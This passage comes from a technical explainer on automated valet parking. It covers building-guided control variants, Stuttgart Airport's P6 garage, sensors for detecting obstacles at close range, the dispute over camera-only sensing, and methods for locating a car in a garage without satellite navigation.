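In variant 2.2, the building commands acceleration and curvature directly. It sends a list of values, normally one for every 40 milliseconds, and the car carries out each at its stated time. The timestamps prevent small variations in radio delay from disturbing the steering. The building tracks the car's movement and corrects any error in the next list. VDA recommends sending a new list at least ten times a second. At 10 km/h, each list has to cover at least 1.85 seconds, or 47 values, so that the car still has steering instructions while it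 brakes after losing contact.

The car does the least in this variant and needs no path-following software, but it still has to work out how much power or braking produces the commanded acceleration on a slope. The drawback is that every course correction depends on the building's sensors and has to be sent over the radio link.

Variant 2.3 adds target speeds and positions to those commands. The car compares the targets with its own odometry and corrects small errors itself, faster than the building could. It resets its odometry to zero for each new list, so errors do not accumulate from one list to the next. VDA says only that this can "potentially" improve accuracy, and gives no measurements comparing the variants.

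Each car declares whether it uses the path interface or the acceleration interface, so a garage must support both to serve every compliant car. Carmakers can choose the method that suits their existing parking software, but suppliers of garage equipment have more to build and test.

### The worked case: Stuttgart Airport's P6

The best-documented Type 2 installation is the one Bosch and Mercedes-Benz built in P6, a garage at Stuttgart Airport run by the parking company Apcoa. Bosch's *Stuttgart airport set to welcome fully automated and driverless parking* describes the plan as of October 2020. Bosch had previously used lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and P6 was to be its first garage to use video cameras instead. The cameras find vacant spaces and detect people or obstacles in the driving aisle. A control centre in the garage calculates the route.

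Cameras usually cost less than lidar, which matters to a supplier equipping many garages. When the approval came in 2022, Bosch planned to equip several hundred worldwide within a few years, although the P6 trial was to start with only two spaces.

In P6, the car converts information from the building into driving manoeuvres. This fits variant 2.1 best, though the companies' announcements don't name a variant. P6 and the VDA specification also have a common origin, since VDA's glossary credits many of its terms to Bosch.

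In November 2022, Mercedes-Benz and Bosch limited the planned service to certain S-Class and electric EQS models built since July 2022 whose owners had activated a connected service called Intelligent Park Pilot. Autocar Pro's *Mercedes-Benz readies seven models for highly automated and driverless parking* later reported a longer list: the S-Class, the EQS and EQE saloons, the new E-Class saloon and estate, and the EQE and EQS SUVs.

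The sources differ on how old a car can be to use the service. CarSifu's *Seven Mercedes-Benz models ready for highly automated and driverless parking* gives December 2020 as the earliest build date, 19 months earlier than the original announcement. Mercedes-Benz may have extended the service to older cars, since the S-Class was already on sale in 2020 with optional preparation for it.

CarSifu describes P6 as the first garage in the world to offer AVP to Mercedes-Benz customers, and says its narrow spaces make it an ideal place for the service. It is unclear whether P6 still offers AVP in 2026. The approval and the longer list of cars show that the companies intended to run a service, but not how many people used it or how long it lasted.

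### Cost: who buys the sensors

A Type 2 operator has to buy sensors for the whole driving area before the first customer arrives, and they cost the same no matter how few cars can use them. In Type 1, the car buyer pays for most of the sensors, but they travel with the car and can also be useful on the road.

Suppose, using invented prices, that equipping a garage costs €300,000 and equipping a car to do the same job costs an extra €600. If people used the feature only in that garage, equipping the building would be cheaper for more than 500 cars. But if those 500 cars also used nine other garages, Type 2 would require ten installations, while the cars' own sensors would work in all ten garages. The same pattern holds for real prices, so Type 2 makes most sense where a large number of cars use a few buildings.

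An operator might recover some of the cost by parking cars more tightly. Bosch estimated in 2020 that driverless parking could fit up to 20% more vehicles into the same space and could use narrow or remote areas that drivers avoid. However, a garage with a handful of eligible cars a day would gain very little. Type 2 therefore has a start-up problem that Type 1 largely avoids, because garages have little reason to invest until the cars exist, and buyers have little reason to want the feature before there are garages where they can use it.

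### Blind spots and the radio link

Sensors in a building can detect what is around a corner before the car reaches it. They can also cover areas hidden from the car by its own bodywork or by a van parked beside it. But they are fixed in place, so a gap in their coverage remains until somebody adds another sensor. VDA requires Type 2 sensors to cover the entire operating area without blind spots, which is hard to guarantee among pillars, where every newly parked car hides a different patch of floor.

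Sensors on the car get closer to an obstacle as the car approaches it, but they cannot detect what is behind the next pillar. Sensors in the building could warn the car about a cyclist coming from behind that pillar, which is the best argument for Type 3.

Type 2 depends most on radio, because the car has no other information about obstacles. If either channel drops while the car is driving, VDA requires the car to brake as hard as it can, switch on its hazard lights and try to reconnect. If both channels are back within 10 seconds of its last permission expiring, the car drives on. Otherwise it ends the trip where it stands. Brief interruptions are therefore safe, but the hard braking is unpleasant for anyone driving close behind.

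VDA calls this braking an "emergency stop" even when the car later continues by itself. ISO would call that a pause, so anyone comparing stop counts from two garages would need to check which definition each garage used.

Type 1 also needs radio coverage, which ISO lists among the requirements common to all types. But losing the link is less urgent for a Type 1 car, because it can still detect a pedestrian and brake.

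### Getting cars and garages to work together

ISO aims for cars from different makers to work in garages run by different companies. But it leaves the message format open because the available radio technology varies between countries, and recommends that the format be settled nationally or regionally. VDA's specification defines one for Type 2. A car that follows this German protocol may therefore not work in a garage built to another region's rules.

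Even when they use the same protocol, the carmaker and the equipment supplier must agree on each type of car, exchange digital certificates and compare their separate analyses of what could go wrong. The effort grows with the number of pairs, and ten carmakers and five equipment suppliers make 50. All seven eligible models in P6 came from the carmaker that helped to develop the system.

The protocol also limits what cars can do. VDA's 2023 version does not support rear-wheel steering, so a car that has it must keep its rear wheels straight and loses the tighter turning circle, which would be most useful in a parking garage. VDA plans to support rear-wheel steering in a later version.

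Type 1 needs less agreement because the building does not control the car's movements. The car still needs a suitable map, a destination and a way to receive commands from the operator. If the car relies on markers, the garage has to install the right kind.

### What happens when one part fails

In a Type 1 garage, a failed sensor normally stops one car, and the others can keep moving until they need to pass it. In a Type 2 garage, a failed camera affects every car that crosses its field of view, and a failure of the central computer can stop all the cars. Stopped cars won't drive into anything, but they could block people trying to leave, and staff may have to move them one by one. ISO therefore lets the operator use remote assistance to move cars away from emergency routes, but this is possible only while enough of the system still works.

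Putting the sensors in the building does not protect against faults in the car. If the car's brakes fail, the building's sensors can detect the problem, but the building cannot stop the car. VDA therefore requires the car to stop within three seconds of a dangerous fault in either the car or the building.

Dividing the work also makes the service available less often, because the car and the building must both be within their operating conditions. If each were ready 99% of the time, independently of the other, both would be ready about 98% of the time. A Type 3 system that splits the work has the same weakness. One that duplicates obstacle detection can catch more hazards, but it may also stop more often, since a false alarm from either side would stop the car.

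### What carmakers are using in 2025 and 2026

Where the sensors are depends on whether a human supervises the car. Self-parking features that work in ordinary car parks, such as Tesla's Summon and Huawei's parking functions, use sensors in the car. They are technically similar to Type 1 systems but are not AVP. Germany's approved AVP service uses sensors in the building. The EU's new approval rules allow either design.

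Factories use both approaches too. In 2022, BMW began testing a system at its plant in Dingolfing, Germany, that lets new cars drive themselves after assembly, and it moved the system to regular use in 2024. Lidar sensors along the route locate each car, and a computer outside the car plans its movements, much as in Type 2. In early 2025, Tesla showed new cars driving themselves from the production line at its factory in Fremont, California, to a loading area using their own cameras and computers, which is closer to Type 1. Neither system is AVP as ISO defines it, because no customer hands over a car.

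A factory is a nearly ideal place for building-based sensors. Thousands of cars use the same short route, most of them only once, so one set of equipment serves them all, including cheaper models with few sensors. The manufacturer controls both the cars and the site, so it mostly avoids the problem of making different companies' systems work together, and it can keep the public out. Success in a factory is therefore encouraging, but it is little evidence of how well the technology would work around families and luggage trolleys in an airport garage.

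Robots that carry cars avoid the choice between the three types. *The Easiest Parking Space You'll Never Have to Find* (Schnell, 2026) announced such a service at London Gatwick in July 2026, run with Stanley Robotics and the first of its kind at a UK airport. Hyundai's robots in Siheung, which Jung describes, work on the same principle. Because the robots move the cars, the service works as well for an old hatchback as for a new S-Class. But the operator has to buy and maintain the robots, and needs one for every car it wants to move at the same time.

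## Detecting obstacles at close range

A self-parking system has to detect everything the car could hit, whether its sensors are in the bumper or on the garage ceiling. At 10 km/h, it rarely needs to detect obstacles far ahead. Detection is hardest within about two metres of the car, where the bodywork blocks the view and many obstacles are low, thin or partly hidden.

### How each sensor measures distance

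An ultrasonic sensor in the bumper emits a pulse of sound too high for people to hear and times the echo, which takes about 6 milliseconds to return from an object 1 m away. The best of Bosch's sixth-generation sensors can measure the distance to a 7.5 cm post between 15 cm and 5.5 m away. It can also detect an object as close as 3 cm, but can't measure the distance at that range. AUMOVIO, a rival supplier, lists a similar range of 10 cm to 6 m on its product page, *Ultrasonic sensor*, and an average time to first detection of less than 140 milliseconds.

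A single echo gives a distance but no direction, so the object could be anywhere along an arc. *Fisheye Camera and Ultrasonic Sensor Fusion* (Das, Paul and colleagues, 2024) explains that each sensor also picks up echoes of its neighbours' pulses, which helps software narrow down the position. Sound works in the dark and on objects of any colour, but BMW (2023) warns owners that detection may suffer if a sensor is dirty, covered by a sticker or misaligned after a parking knock. Sound also travels about 7% faster at 30°C than at −10°C, so without a temperature correction the car could misjudge the distance to a wall 1 m away by several centimetres.

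A surround-view system usually has four cameras, one on each side of the car. Their fisheye lenses cover 180 degrees or more but heavily distort the image. Cameras capture shape and colour in detail but do not measure distance, so software has to estimate it. Das and colleagues say that cameras typically perform poorly below about 2.5 lux, in sun glare and in dense shadow.

Radar measures the distance, angle and relative speed of whatever reflects its radio waves. *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet*, a 2023 review, recommends it for dust, smoke and rain, although Das and colleagues say bad weather strongly affects medium-range radar. Radar shows shapes only coarsely, according to *ObsDriveBench* (2026). Short-range models reach about 30 m, but reflections from nearby signs and guardrails can look like real obstacles, a serious drawback among rows of parked cars.

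Lidar measures distance precisely by timing the return of laser pulses. *AD²* (2026) lists lidar's weaknesses as gaps between the layers of beams, poor detection of dark and shiny objects, and sensitivity to weather. If the layers are 1.3 degrees apart, the gap between them at 5 m is 11 cm, so the beams can easily miss a chain. A lidar on the roof also has a blind zone near the car. If the lidar is 1.8 m high and its lowest beam points 30 degrees down, the blind zone covers about 2 m of floor beside the car.

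| Sensor | Typical range | Blind zone | What degrades it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasonic | 15 cm to 5.5 m | No distance reading below about 15 cm; objects above or below the beam | Dirt, ice, stickers, misalignment, heavy rain |
| Surround camera | No fixed limit; a few metres for parking | Anything behind the car's own bodywork | Darkness, glare, dense shadow, a dirty lens |
| Short-range radar | Up to 30 m | Varies by model | Stray reflections from nearby objects |
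| Lidar | Up to about 200 m | Gaps between beams; floor close to a roof-mounted unit | Fog, rain, dark or shiny surfaces |

### How a bonnet hides a post

Suppose a family car has a camera behind the windscreen, 1.4 m above the ground, and the front edge of its bonnet is 1.8 m ahead of the camera and 0.8 m above the ground. These dimensions are invented but plausible. The camera's lowest line of sight over the bonnet drops 0.6 m in 1.8 m, or 1 m in every 3 m, and continues at that slope beyond the edge.

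A car's bonnet can hide low obstacles from a camera mounted behind its front edge. If the camera is at height *h* and the bonnet edge is at height *b*, a distance *L* ahead of the camera, a post of height *p* drops out of view at *L* × (*b* − *p*) / (*h* − *b*) from the bonnet edge. With *b* = 0.8 m and *L* / (*h* − *b*) = 3, a 50 cm post disappears at 3 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.9 m, a 12 cm kerb at about 2 m, and the ground at 2.4 m.

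A camera at the edge of the car has a much smaller blind zone. A reversing camera 0.9 m above the ground, with a bumper that sticks out 10 cm beyond it at a height of 0.6 m, keeps the same post in view until it is about 3 cm from the bumper, provided the lens covers a wide enough angle downwards. A camera in the front bumper would likewise remove most of the blind zone ahead.

Software can partly compensate by keeping the post on a map after it disappears from view and using odometry to update its position relative to the car. This works if the camera had a clear view of the post on the way in. It works less well when an empty car starts up after being parked, because the map may be gone, and even a saved map would not show a child who has since sat down in front of the bumper.

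Ultrasonic sensors fill part of the gap, but their beams also cover a limited angle. One that Bosch makes for off-road machinery covers 35 degrees above and below its axis (Bosch, 2024). If it were mounted in a bumper 50 cm above the ground, its beam would pass over a 12 cm kerb less than about 54 cm away, and under a 1 m high gate arm less than about 71 cm away. The beam fades gradually at its edges, so an object just outside it may still return a weak echo.

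### From camera images to a map of occupied space

A planner needs to know which parts of the floor are free, but a camera produces a flat picture. *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (Kumar, Brophy et al., 2025) describes a common way to convert the picture into a map of the floor. A neural network first extracts features from the image, such as edges and textures. For each point in the image, it then estimates the probability that the object there is at each of several distances.

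Suppose the network gives a 70% chance that a grey patch is 3 m away and a 30% chance that it is 4 m away. It places 70% of the patch's features at 3 m along the line of sight and 30% at 4 m. After doing this for every camera, it adds up the features in each vertical column to produce a grid seen from above, called a bird's-eye view. Further layers then find objects in that grid.

Adding up the columns reduces computation but makes height harder to recover. *Progressive Bird's Eye View Perception for Safety-Critical Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists poor height estimates among the limits of such methods. An occupancy network keeps the third dimension by dividing the space around the car into small boxes and estimating whether each is full or empty. In principle, it can distinguish a raised gate arm from a lowered one. *OccTrack360* (Lin, Luo and colleagues, 2026) still lists fisheye distortion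 and errors in placing objects among the core challenges.

Both kinds of map are useful mainly because they can include an object without classifying it, as long as the system detects that something solid is there. A conventional detector is trained to recognise a list of classes such as "car", "pedestrian" and "bicycle", so it may miss a rolled-up carpet lying in the aisle if no class on the list fits.

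Das and colleagues built a system that detects obstacles behind a reversing car with a rear camera and ultrasonic sensors. It labels areas of a grid as obstacle or background, and the grid covers 6 m behind the car and to each side. They trained and tested it on 35 short scenes with obstacles such as cartons, pillars and a dummy pedestrian. With the camera alone, its recall (the share of what was actually there that it detected) was 0.52. Adding six ultrasonic sensors raised recall to 0.94 and cut the average distance error from 34 cm to 8 cm.

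The results also show that a map without named classes still depends on its training. The camera-only version found every square pillar but none of the round pillars or bicycles. The ultrasonic version placed round pillars to within about 7 cm on average but misplaced bottle crates by almost 2 m, while the camera-only version found nearly all the crates. Because there were only eight test scenes, these figures are better evidence that the sensors complement each other than of how often a production car would miss a bicycle. Five of the seven authors also worked for Valeo, which sells parking sensors.

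Recognising classes remains useful because it helps distinguish objects that may move, such as people, from fixed ones, such as pillars. Tesla now uses both approaches. According to NHTSA, it added an occupancy network to Summon in February 2025 and detections from a separate neural network that November.

### Objects that are hard to detect

Short bollards are hard to detect. They are narrow, so they occupy few pixels and reflect little sound, and many are low enough to be hidden by the bonnet. They often stand at the corners of spaces, where the car swings towards them as it turns.

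Kerbs are low, and concrete ones are often the same colour as the floor. The car must also measure a kerb's height, because its bumper can safely overhang a low kerb but not a high one. *Annotation-Free Curb Detection Leveraging Altitude Difference Image* (2024) notes that ultrasonic sensors are a very cheap way to find kerbs but are less accurate and have a shorter range than the alternatives. Newer sensors may narrow that gap. Bosch's *Ultrasonic sensor* advertises AI-based height classification, and Bosch's *Ultrasonic chipsets empower the next generation of AI based parking assistance* describes chips that pass on raw echo data for AI systems to interpret.

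A gate arm leaves the floor beneath it clear, so a system that looks mainly for free floor may plan a path straight through the arm. The beams of the bumper sensors may also pass underneath. Because the arm moves, an observation from two seconds ago may be wrong. The system has to check again just before the car passes, and wait if the arm is still rising.

Chains and ropes are thinner still and sag in the middle. From a few metres away, a chain may be only a pixel or two thick in a camera image, against a patterned background, and it can hang between two lidar layers. The posts at either end are easier to detect, but if the system detects only the posts, the planner treats the space between them as a gap the car can drive through.

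An overhanging load, such as a ladder on a van, may be entirely above a car's bumper sensors, which then measure the distance to the van's bumper even if the ladder is a metre closer. A bird's-eye map can contain the same error if its software gives most weight to objects that touch the floor. VDA's rules do not require AVP systems in exclusive traffic to detect loads that protrude into the aisle. Instead, the operator must assign such a vehicle a space where its load is out of other cars' way, such as a corner, or close the aisle to automated cars.

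When a child is beside a parked car, echoes from the child and the much larger car return almost together, so software may merge them into one obstacle. Merging them does no harm if the moving car keeps clear of both, but a child partly under the parked car may have only an arm or a leg in the aisle. Training images of such scenes are probably scarce too.

A planner that lets the car drive over low objects can add to the danger. *Multimodal Classification Network Guided Trajectory Planning for Four-Wheel Independent Steering Autonomous Parking* (2025) describes a planner that sorts static obstacles into three groups: those it must avoid, those it may drive over slowly, and those low enough to pass between the wheels. Pedestrians are always in the first group. But a small child lying down may be little higher than the car's ground clearance, so the system must recognise the child as a person,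 and a map that shows only occupied space is not enough for that.

A pedestrian behind a pillar is easy to recognise once visible. Until then, a car without help from the building's sensors can reduce the risk only by driving slowly. The German Association of the Automotive Industry (VDA) accepts that automated valet parking may be unable to avoid a collision if somebody steps out from behind an obstacle too late for a human driver to stop with full braking.

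### What the building has to provide

Because some objects are hard to detect, the rules for AVP garages restrict what the car may encounter. VDA recommends at least 20 lux, eight times the level at which cameras typically begin to perform poorly, along the centre lines of driveways and walkways, in the middle of each parking space and at any markers used for localisation. The light may be weaker towards the edges, so a garage can comply and still have dim strips between parked cars, where a child is hardest to see. If the lights fail altogether, the system must stop the car.

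In mixed traffic, speed bumps may be no higher than 8.5 cm, because the system might detect a taller one as an obstacle. A garage should not use chains or ropes to close off an area, since the system may not classify them as obstacles. Barriers have to be larger than the small test object that ISO specifies. These are simple ways to avoid difficult detection problems, but someone has to inspect the building, and a contractor can reintroduce a problem by roping off a wet patch of floor.

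The rule against sensor blind spots in Type 2 garages has a practical limit, because ceiling sensors cannot detect what is beneath a parked car.

The rules only require AVP to work in indoor garages with paved floors, where weather has little effect. Outdoor operation is optional, and VDA expects an operator to close snow-covered areas. With summoning, the user has to watch for hazards such as ropes, dark corners and snow.

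### Dirty, wet and snow-covered cameras

Surround cameras are mounted outside the car, with no windscreen or wipers to protect them, so tyre spray, mud and snow can reach the lens. The system has to detect when a lens is obscured, because otherwise it may treat the hidden area as empty.

Researchers commonly train a neural network to recognise the blockage from the camera's image. *WoodScape* (2019), a collection of fisheye images, distinguishes opaque soiling (usually mud or dust) from transparent soiling (usually water or ice). *TiledSoilingNet* (2020) divides the image into tiles and estimates how much of each is covered, so that software can keep using the clean parts.

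A system's camera checks can miss a partly blocked lens. *Surround-View Cameras based Holistic Visual Perception for Automated Driving* (2022) gives an example in which a drop of water on the lens barely affects detection of a bus behind it but badly disrupts the software that marks out the road surface. A system that checked only whether it could still detect vehicles might accept that image, even though it could no longer reliably identify free floor space.

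Once the system detects soiling, it can wash the lens, rely less on that camera or switch off the functions that depend on it. *SoilingNet* (2019) describes all three responses and notes that someone has to refill the washer tank. If washing fails, switching off those functions is usually the safest choice for an empty car, because the car can stay where it is.

Snow is a particular problem for cameras because a snow-covered lens and a clean lens pointing at a snowbank can produce similar pale, featureless images. Software can check whether the image changes as expected while the car is moving, but it can't do this when the car has just been switched on and hasn't moved yet. The lenses may also have been collecting snow or condensation for days. Tesla's updates after the two snow crashes in NHTSA's Summon investigation addressed this problem. Ultrasonic sensors don't fully replace cameras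 because ice and slush can block them too, but Bosch's current models can detect when they are blocked.

### The dispute over camera-only sensing

Most carmakers combine cameras with other sensors. Tesla stopped using radar in mid-2021, according to Carscoops' *Feds Expand Tesla FSD Investigation After Visibility Failures*, and began removing ultrasonic sensors in 2022. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, argues that conflicting sensor readings confuse the system and that this is riskier than relying on one kind of sensor, according to an AI-generated article published by 试驾备忘录, *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (2026).

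The argument has some merit. If a camera shows an empty aisle and an ultrasonic sensor reports an object, the software has to choose between them, and Das and colleagues' misplaced crates show that the ultrasonic sensor can be badly wrong. But at parking speed the car can stop whenever the sensors disagree. It will sometimes stop unnecessarily, which is annoying but seldom dangerous.

Measurements from 2025 mostly support combining sensors. Kumar, Brophy and colleagues blurred parts of camera images to imitate a soiled lens and measured how well BEVFusion, a published system, detected objects. They used mean average precision, a score out of 100 that reflects both missed objects and false alarms. The blurring cut the score from 35.6 to 20.9 with cameras alone, but only from 68.5 to 65.7 with cameras and lidar together.

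The combined system's weakness was its heavy reliance on lidar. When the researchers removed many of the lidar points, its score dropped to 50.1, which was still well above the score for clean cameras alone.

Adding radar helped less in Kumar, Truong and colleagues (2025), *Minimizing Occlusion Effect on Multi-View Camera Perception in BEV with Multi-Sensor Fusion*, which scored how well the predicted areas of vehicles overlapped the real ones. Soiling the cameras lowered the score from 47.4 to 34.3 without radar and from 55.7 to 43.1 with it. Radar therefore barely reduced the loss, and soiled cameras with radar did worse than clean cameras alone. With lidar as well, soiling lowered the score from 64.5 to 54.5.

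Results from 2026 suggest that lidar alone does not solve the weather problem, although heavier snow does not always make it perform worse. *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026) studied vehicles that share sensor data. In bad-weather scenes, the best lidar-only method scored 38.3, compared with 55.4 for a method that combined radar and cameras and 64.7 for one that combined lidar and radar. Yet Yang and Bos (2026), in *Beyond the Snowflakes*, found that in two sets of recordings lidar detected vehicles better as snowfall grew heavier. Falling snow added noise, but the vehicles also returned more laser points, possibly because settled snow made them larger and less shiny. A label such as "heavy snow" is therefore a poor predictor of how a sensor will perform.

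These studies tested research systems in road traffic, where objects can be tens of metres away, and none tested Tesla's software. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) found that perception suffers more the farther away an object is, which suggests that the road results may overstate the problem for parking. The study also found that poor light, which is common in garages, had the greatest effect of any condition it examined.

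Evidence from Tesla's own cars is mixed. Summon's low rate of reported incidents and lack of reported injuries suggest that cameras are adequate for most trips. But NHTSA's investigation covered cars built since 2016, including some built with radar and ultrasonic sensors, so it did not isolate the effect of using cameras alone. In July 2026 NHTSA also closed an investigation of 695,000 Teslas over unexpected braking on the road, citing a low demonstrated hazard (Reuters, *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*, 2026).

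A separate investigation concerns nine crashes, one of them fatal, involving Full Self-Driving, Tesla's supervised system for road driving, in glare, fog or airborne dust. NHTSA (2026) found that, in the crashes it had reviewed by March 2026, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or to warn of the impairment, until immediately before impact. In July, NHTSA requested everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considered relevant to the limits of a camera-only system (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). The request does not establish that radar would have prevented any of the crashes.

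For parking, the case for a second kind of sensor is strongest close to the bumper, because a camera may have no view there and an ultrasonic sensor is cheap. It would help most with bollards and walls in the dark, and much less with gate arms, overhanging loads and chains. Handling those requires better cameras, better software or car parks that don't have them.

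## Finding the car's position and planning a path without satellite navigation

To use a map of free floor, the system must also work out where the car is and how to steer it into its space. On an open road, satellite navigation gives a rough position that other sensors refine. That rough position is unavailable in a garage, where a parking space typically leaves about 30 cm on either side of the car.

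### Why garages are hard

Without satellite navigation, the system has to locate the car by comparing its surroundings with a map, but a garage looks much the same from one place to the next. Identical pillars may stand every 8 m, and identical marked parking spaces may repeat every 2.5 m. If the software matches a space to its neighbour on the map, the calculated position looks plausible but is off by one space.

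Many places in a garage look alike, which also causes problems while a car is making the map. Mapping software corrects its errors when it recognises that the car has returned to a place it passed earlier. If it mistakes one place for another, it pulls the two together and distorts the map between them. *AVM-SLAM* (2023) therefore adds a check before accepting a match.

In a multi-storey garage, the system can also mistake one floor for another. Floors often have the same layout, so a view of level 2 can match the map of level 3 almost perfectly. To tell them apart, the system has to keep track of the ramps the car has used or find something unique to each floor.

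Parked cars hide the painted lines and make poor landmarks because they come and go. The rest of the view is often bare, unevenly lit wall. *VIPS-Odom* (2024) reports that having too few stable visual features causes errors to build up and, in extreme cases, makes the position estimate fail. Its method also tracks the outlines of parking spaces as landmarks.

The lack of a satellite signal also makes these methods hard to test. Shao, Shen and colleagues (2023) note in *SLAM for Indoor Parking* that good public test data are scarce because it is difficult to establish a car's true path indoors. Some researchers therefore test in outdoor car parks, where a precise satellite receiver can record the true path, although the methods will have to work in garages.

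### How wheel-based estimates drift

For odometry, the car's sensors count wheel rotations and measure how fast the car is turning. Errors add up along with the movements.

Suppose a tyre had a radius of 320 mm when new and has lost 3 mm of tread. Each rotation now covers 0.9% less ground, so when the software has counted 100 m, the car has travelled about 94 cm less. Errors in heading are worse. If the estimated heading drifts by *k* radians per metre, the sideways error after *s* metres is about ½*ks*². With a drift of 1° every 50 m, the car is 44 cm off its line after 50 m and 1.75 m off after 100 m, which is most of the width of a parking space.

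*Front–Rear Camera Switching Strategy for Indoor Localization in Automated Valet Parking Systems* (2025) reports tests of a Genesis GV60 in an indoor car park in South Korea, which used a 32-channel lidar to establish the car's true position. On a straight aisle, the position estimated from the car's motion sensors was off by up to 49 cm. On a course with bends, it was off by up to 84 cm in one direction and 1.45 m in the other. The researchers' target for safe parking was 30 cm.

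Wheel sensors drift over longer distances, but they are accurate over a few metres and work in the dark, so nearly every system uses them to track the car's position between sightings of fixed landmarks.

### Markers on walls and pillars

A garage can provide those fixed points itself. ISO distinguishes coded markers, which have unique identities, from anonymous markers, which don't. From a coded marker, the system can identify which part of the building the car is in, including the floor. An anonymous marker can only refine a position estimate that is already roughly right. If identical markers are 5 m apart, the software will pick the wrong one when its estimate is off by more than 2.5 m.

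A coded marker for a camera is typically a printed square pattern. Software finds the square's four corners in the image and uses their positions to calculate the marker's distance and angle. It then works out the car's position from the marker's location on the map. A single camera cannot distinguish a small, near object from a large, distant one, so Fang, Chen and colleagues (2020) also used markers to set the scale of the map in *Marker-Based Mapping and Localization for Autonomous Valet Parking*. They chose markers because changes in lighting and appearance often make ordinary visual methods fail over time.

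The GV60 combined marker detections and motion-sensor data in an extended Kalman filter. The filter predicts the car's position from its movement, then corrects the prediction whenever the camera detects a marker. In one dimension, the correction is a fraction *K* = *P* / (*P* + *R*) of the gap between the predicted and measured positions, where *P* and *R* are the variances (squared typical errors) of the prediction and the measurement. If the prediction is typically off by 50 cm and the marker measurement by 10 cm, *K* is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.01), or 0.96, so the filter moves its estimate 96% of the way to the measured position.

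With markers, the largest errors on the course with bends fell to 28 cm and 33 cm. But the camera measured markers reliably only up to about 7 m away, so the markers ahead of the car went out of range as it reversed into a space, when it needed the most accuracy.

The researchers therefore switched to the rear camera for the last part of the manoeuvre. Their first version switched at a fixed line on the map and flipped rapidly between the two cameras near it. The final version switches only when the car is 1 m past the line and has turned more than 45° from the aisle, and switches back only when the car is 1 m beyond the line on the other side. In a complete parking run, this cut the largest errors from 42 cm to 28 cm in one direction and from 33 cm to 30 cm in the other. The system just met its target in each direction, but if both errors had occurred together, the car would have been 41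 cm from its estimated position.

### Maps of painted lines and arrows

Most garages already have floor markings that a car can use to find its position, at no extra cost to the operator. Simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM) methods build a map while working out the car's position on it. AVP-SLAM, a well-known example from 2020, uses four surround cameras. A neural network detects parking lines, guide signs and similar features, and software places them on a map seen from above. On a later visit, the software shifts and rotates the current view until it fits the map as closely as possible.

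*LESS-Map* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2023) aims to improve the fit by storing each marking as a set of straight edges and recording which side of each edge is painted, so that the software does not match the left edge of a line to the right edge. In an outdoor car park, the typical (root mean square) error of the mapped path was 26 cm, compared with 35 cm for AVP-SLAM and 58 cm for ORB-SLAM2, which tracks distinctive points instead of markings. The map took up 433 kilobytes, compared with 55 megabytes for ORB-SLAM2. The paper's tables label the errors as centimetres, but the figures are evidently in metres, because an error of 0.26 cm would be smaller than that of the satellite receiver used as the reference.

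The software was more accurate when it only had to locate the car on a finished map. With a map made on a sunny day, its average error was 7 cm in sunshine and at dusk, and 14 cm under cloud. The largest errors ranged from 39 cm to 60 cm, which would put a car across the line of its space. The researchers ran this test without motion sensors, which would smooth out many of these large errors in practice.

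Another option is to draw the map in advance as a set of exact lines and corners, called a vector map. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) took this approach with surround cameras in *AVP-Loc*. Zhang and Cao (2023), in *Research on AVP Localization Algorithm Based on Vector Map*, tested a similar method at the Chinese carmaker FAW. Their network recognises only parking spaces, arrows, road lines and zebra crossings. Software then finds the position at which the detected corners and lines lie closest to those on the map, and combines the result with data from the car's motion sensors.

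The average error was 11.1 cm and 0.28°, compared with 12.1 cm and 0.30° for AVP-SLAM in the same tests. The one-centimetre difference is too small to show which method is better. The error was calculated from movements between pairs of moments, so it would largely exclude a constant offset from the map. Both methods depend on painted markings. *Why Not Replace?* (2025) points out that vector maps work mainly where markings are clear, which rules out many gravel car parks and private drives.

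### Radio and cameras in the building

Ultra-wideband radio can locate a car without light or painted markings. A tag on the vehicle exchanges very short pulses with fixed anchors in the building, and software converts the travel times into distances. Because radio waves travel 30 cm in a billionth of a second, small timing errors matter. If a pillar blocks the direct path, the pulse may arrive after reflecting off a wall, which makes the measured distance too long.

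*U-Parking* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested the method in an indoor area of 30 by 38 m. With ultra-wideband alone, the tracking error averaged 24 cm but reached 2.35 m. The system compares each radio position with a prediction from motion sensors and gives it less weight if the two are far apart. Together with other improvements, this cut the mean error to 12 cm and the maximum to 52 cm. The test vehicle was a small robot that steers by driving its left and right wheels at different speeds, so the results are better evidence of how well the radio positioning works than of how a car would park.

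Cameras in the building can locate a car without any equipment on the car, but the software has to account for the height of the part they detect. If a camera 2.5 m above the floor detects a headlight 10 m away and 0.5 m above the floor, software that assumes the headlight is on the floor will place it 12.5 m away. The system therefore has to find the points where the tyres touch the ground, or use the known dimensions of the car. The German protocol for building-guided cars requires an accuracy of 5 cm and 2°, which is stricter than the average accuracy in any of the tests above.

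| Method | Test | Average error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion sensors only | Car in an indoor car park, with bends | Not stated | 1.45 m |
| Motion sensors and coded markers | The same | Not stated | 33 cm |
| Map of painted markings | Car in an outdoor car park | 7 to 14 cm | 60 cm |
| Prepared vector map | Recorded real-world data | 11 cm | Not stated |
| Ultra-wideband and motion sensors | Small robot indoors | 12 cm | 52 cm |

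For the first two rows, the largest error is along a single direction. The tests used different routes and references, so the table is a poor guide to which method is best. Average errors near 10 cm are common in these tests, as are occasional errors several times larger. The large errors matter more for parking, because a single one can make the car hit a pillar.

### Learning a route from one drive

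A private driveway rarely has markers, anchors or a prepared map. *Trained Trajectory based Automated Parking System using Visual SLAM* (2020) notes that commercial maps can give a position to within about 10 cm but are expensive to maintain, and that in many countries, including Germany, companies cannot legally map private residential areas. The car therefore has to make its own map while the owner drives.

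During that drive, software picks out distinctive points in the camera images, such as the corner of a window frame. It tracks each point from one image to the next and calculates the point's position from how it shifts as the car moves. The car stores these points along with the path it took. On a later visit, it looks for the same points to find its place on the path, then follows the path and corrects its position as it goes. Because the car has limited computing power, the stored map is sparse, with enough detail to locate the car but too little to show every obstacle.

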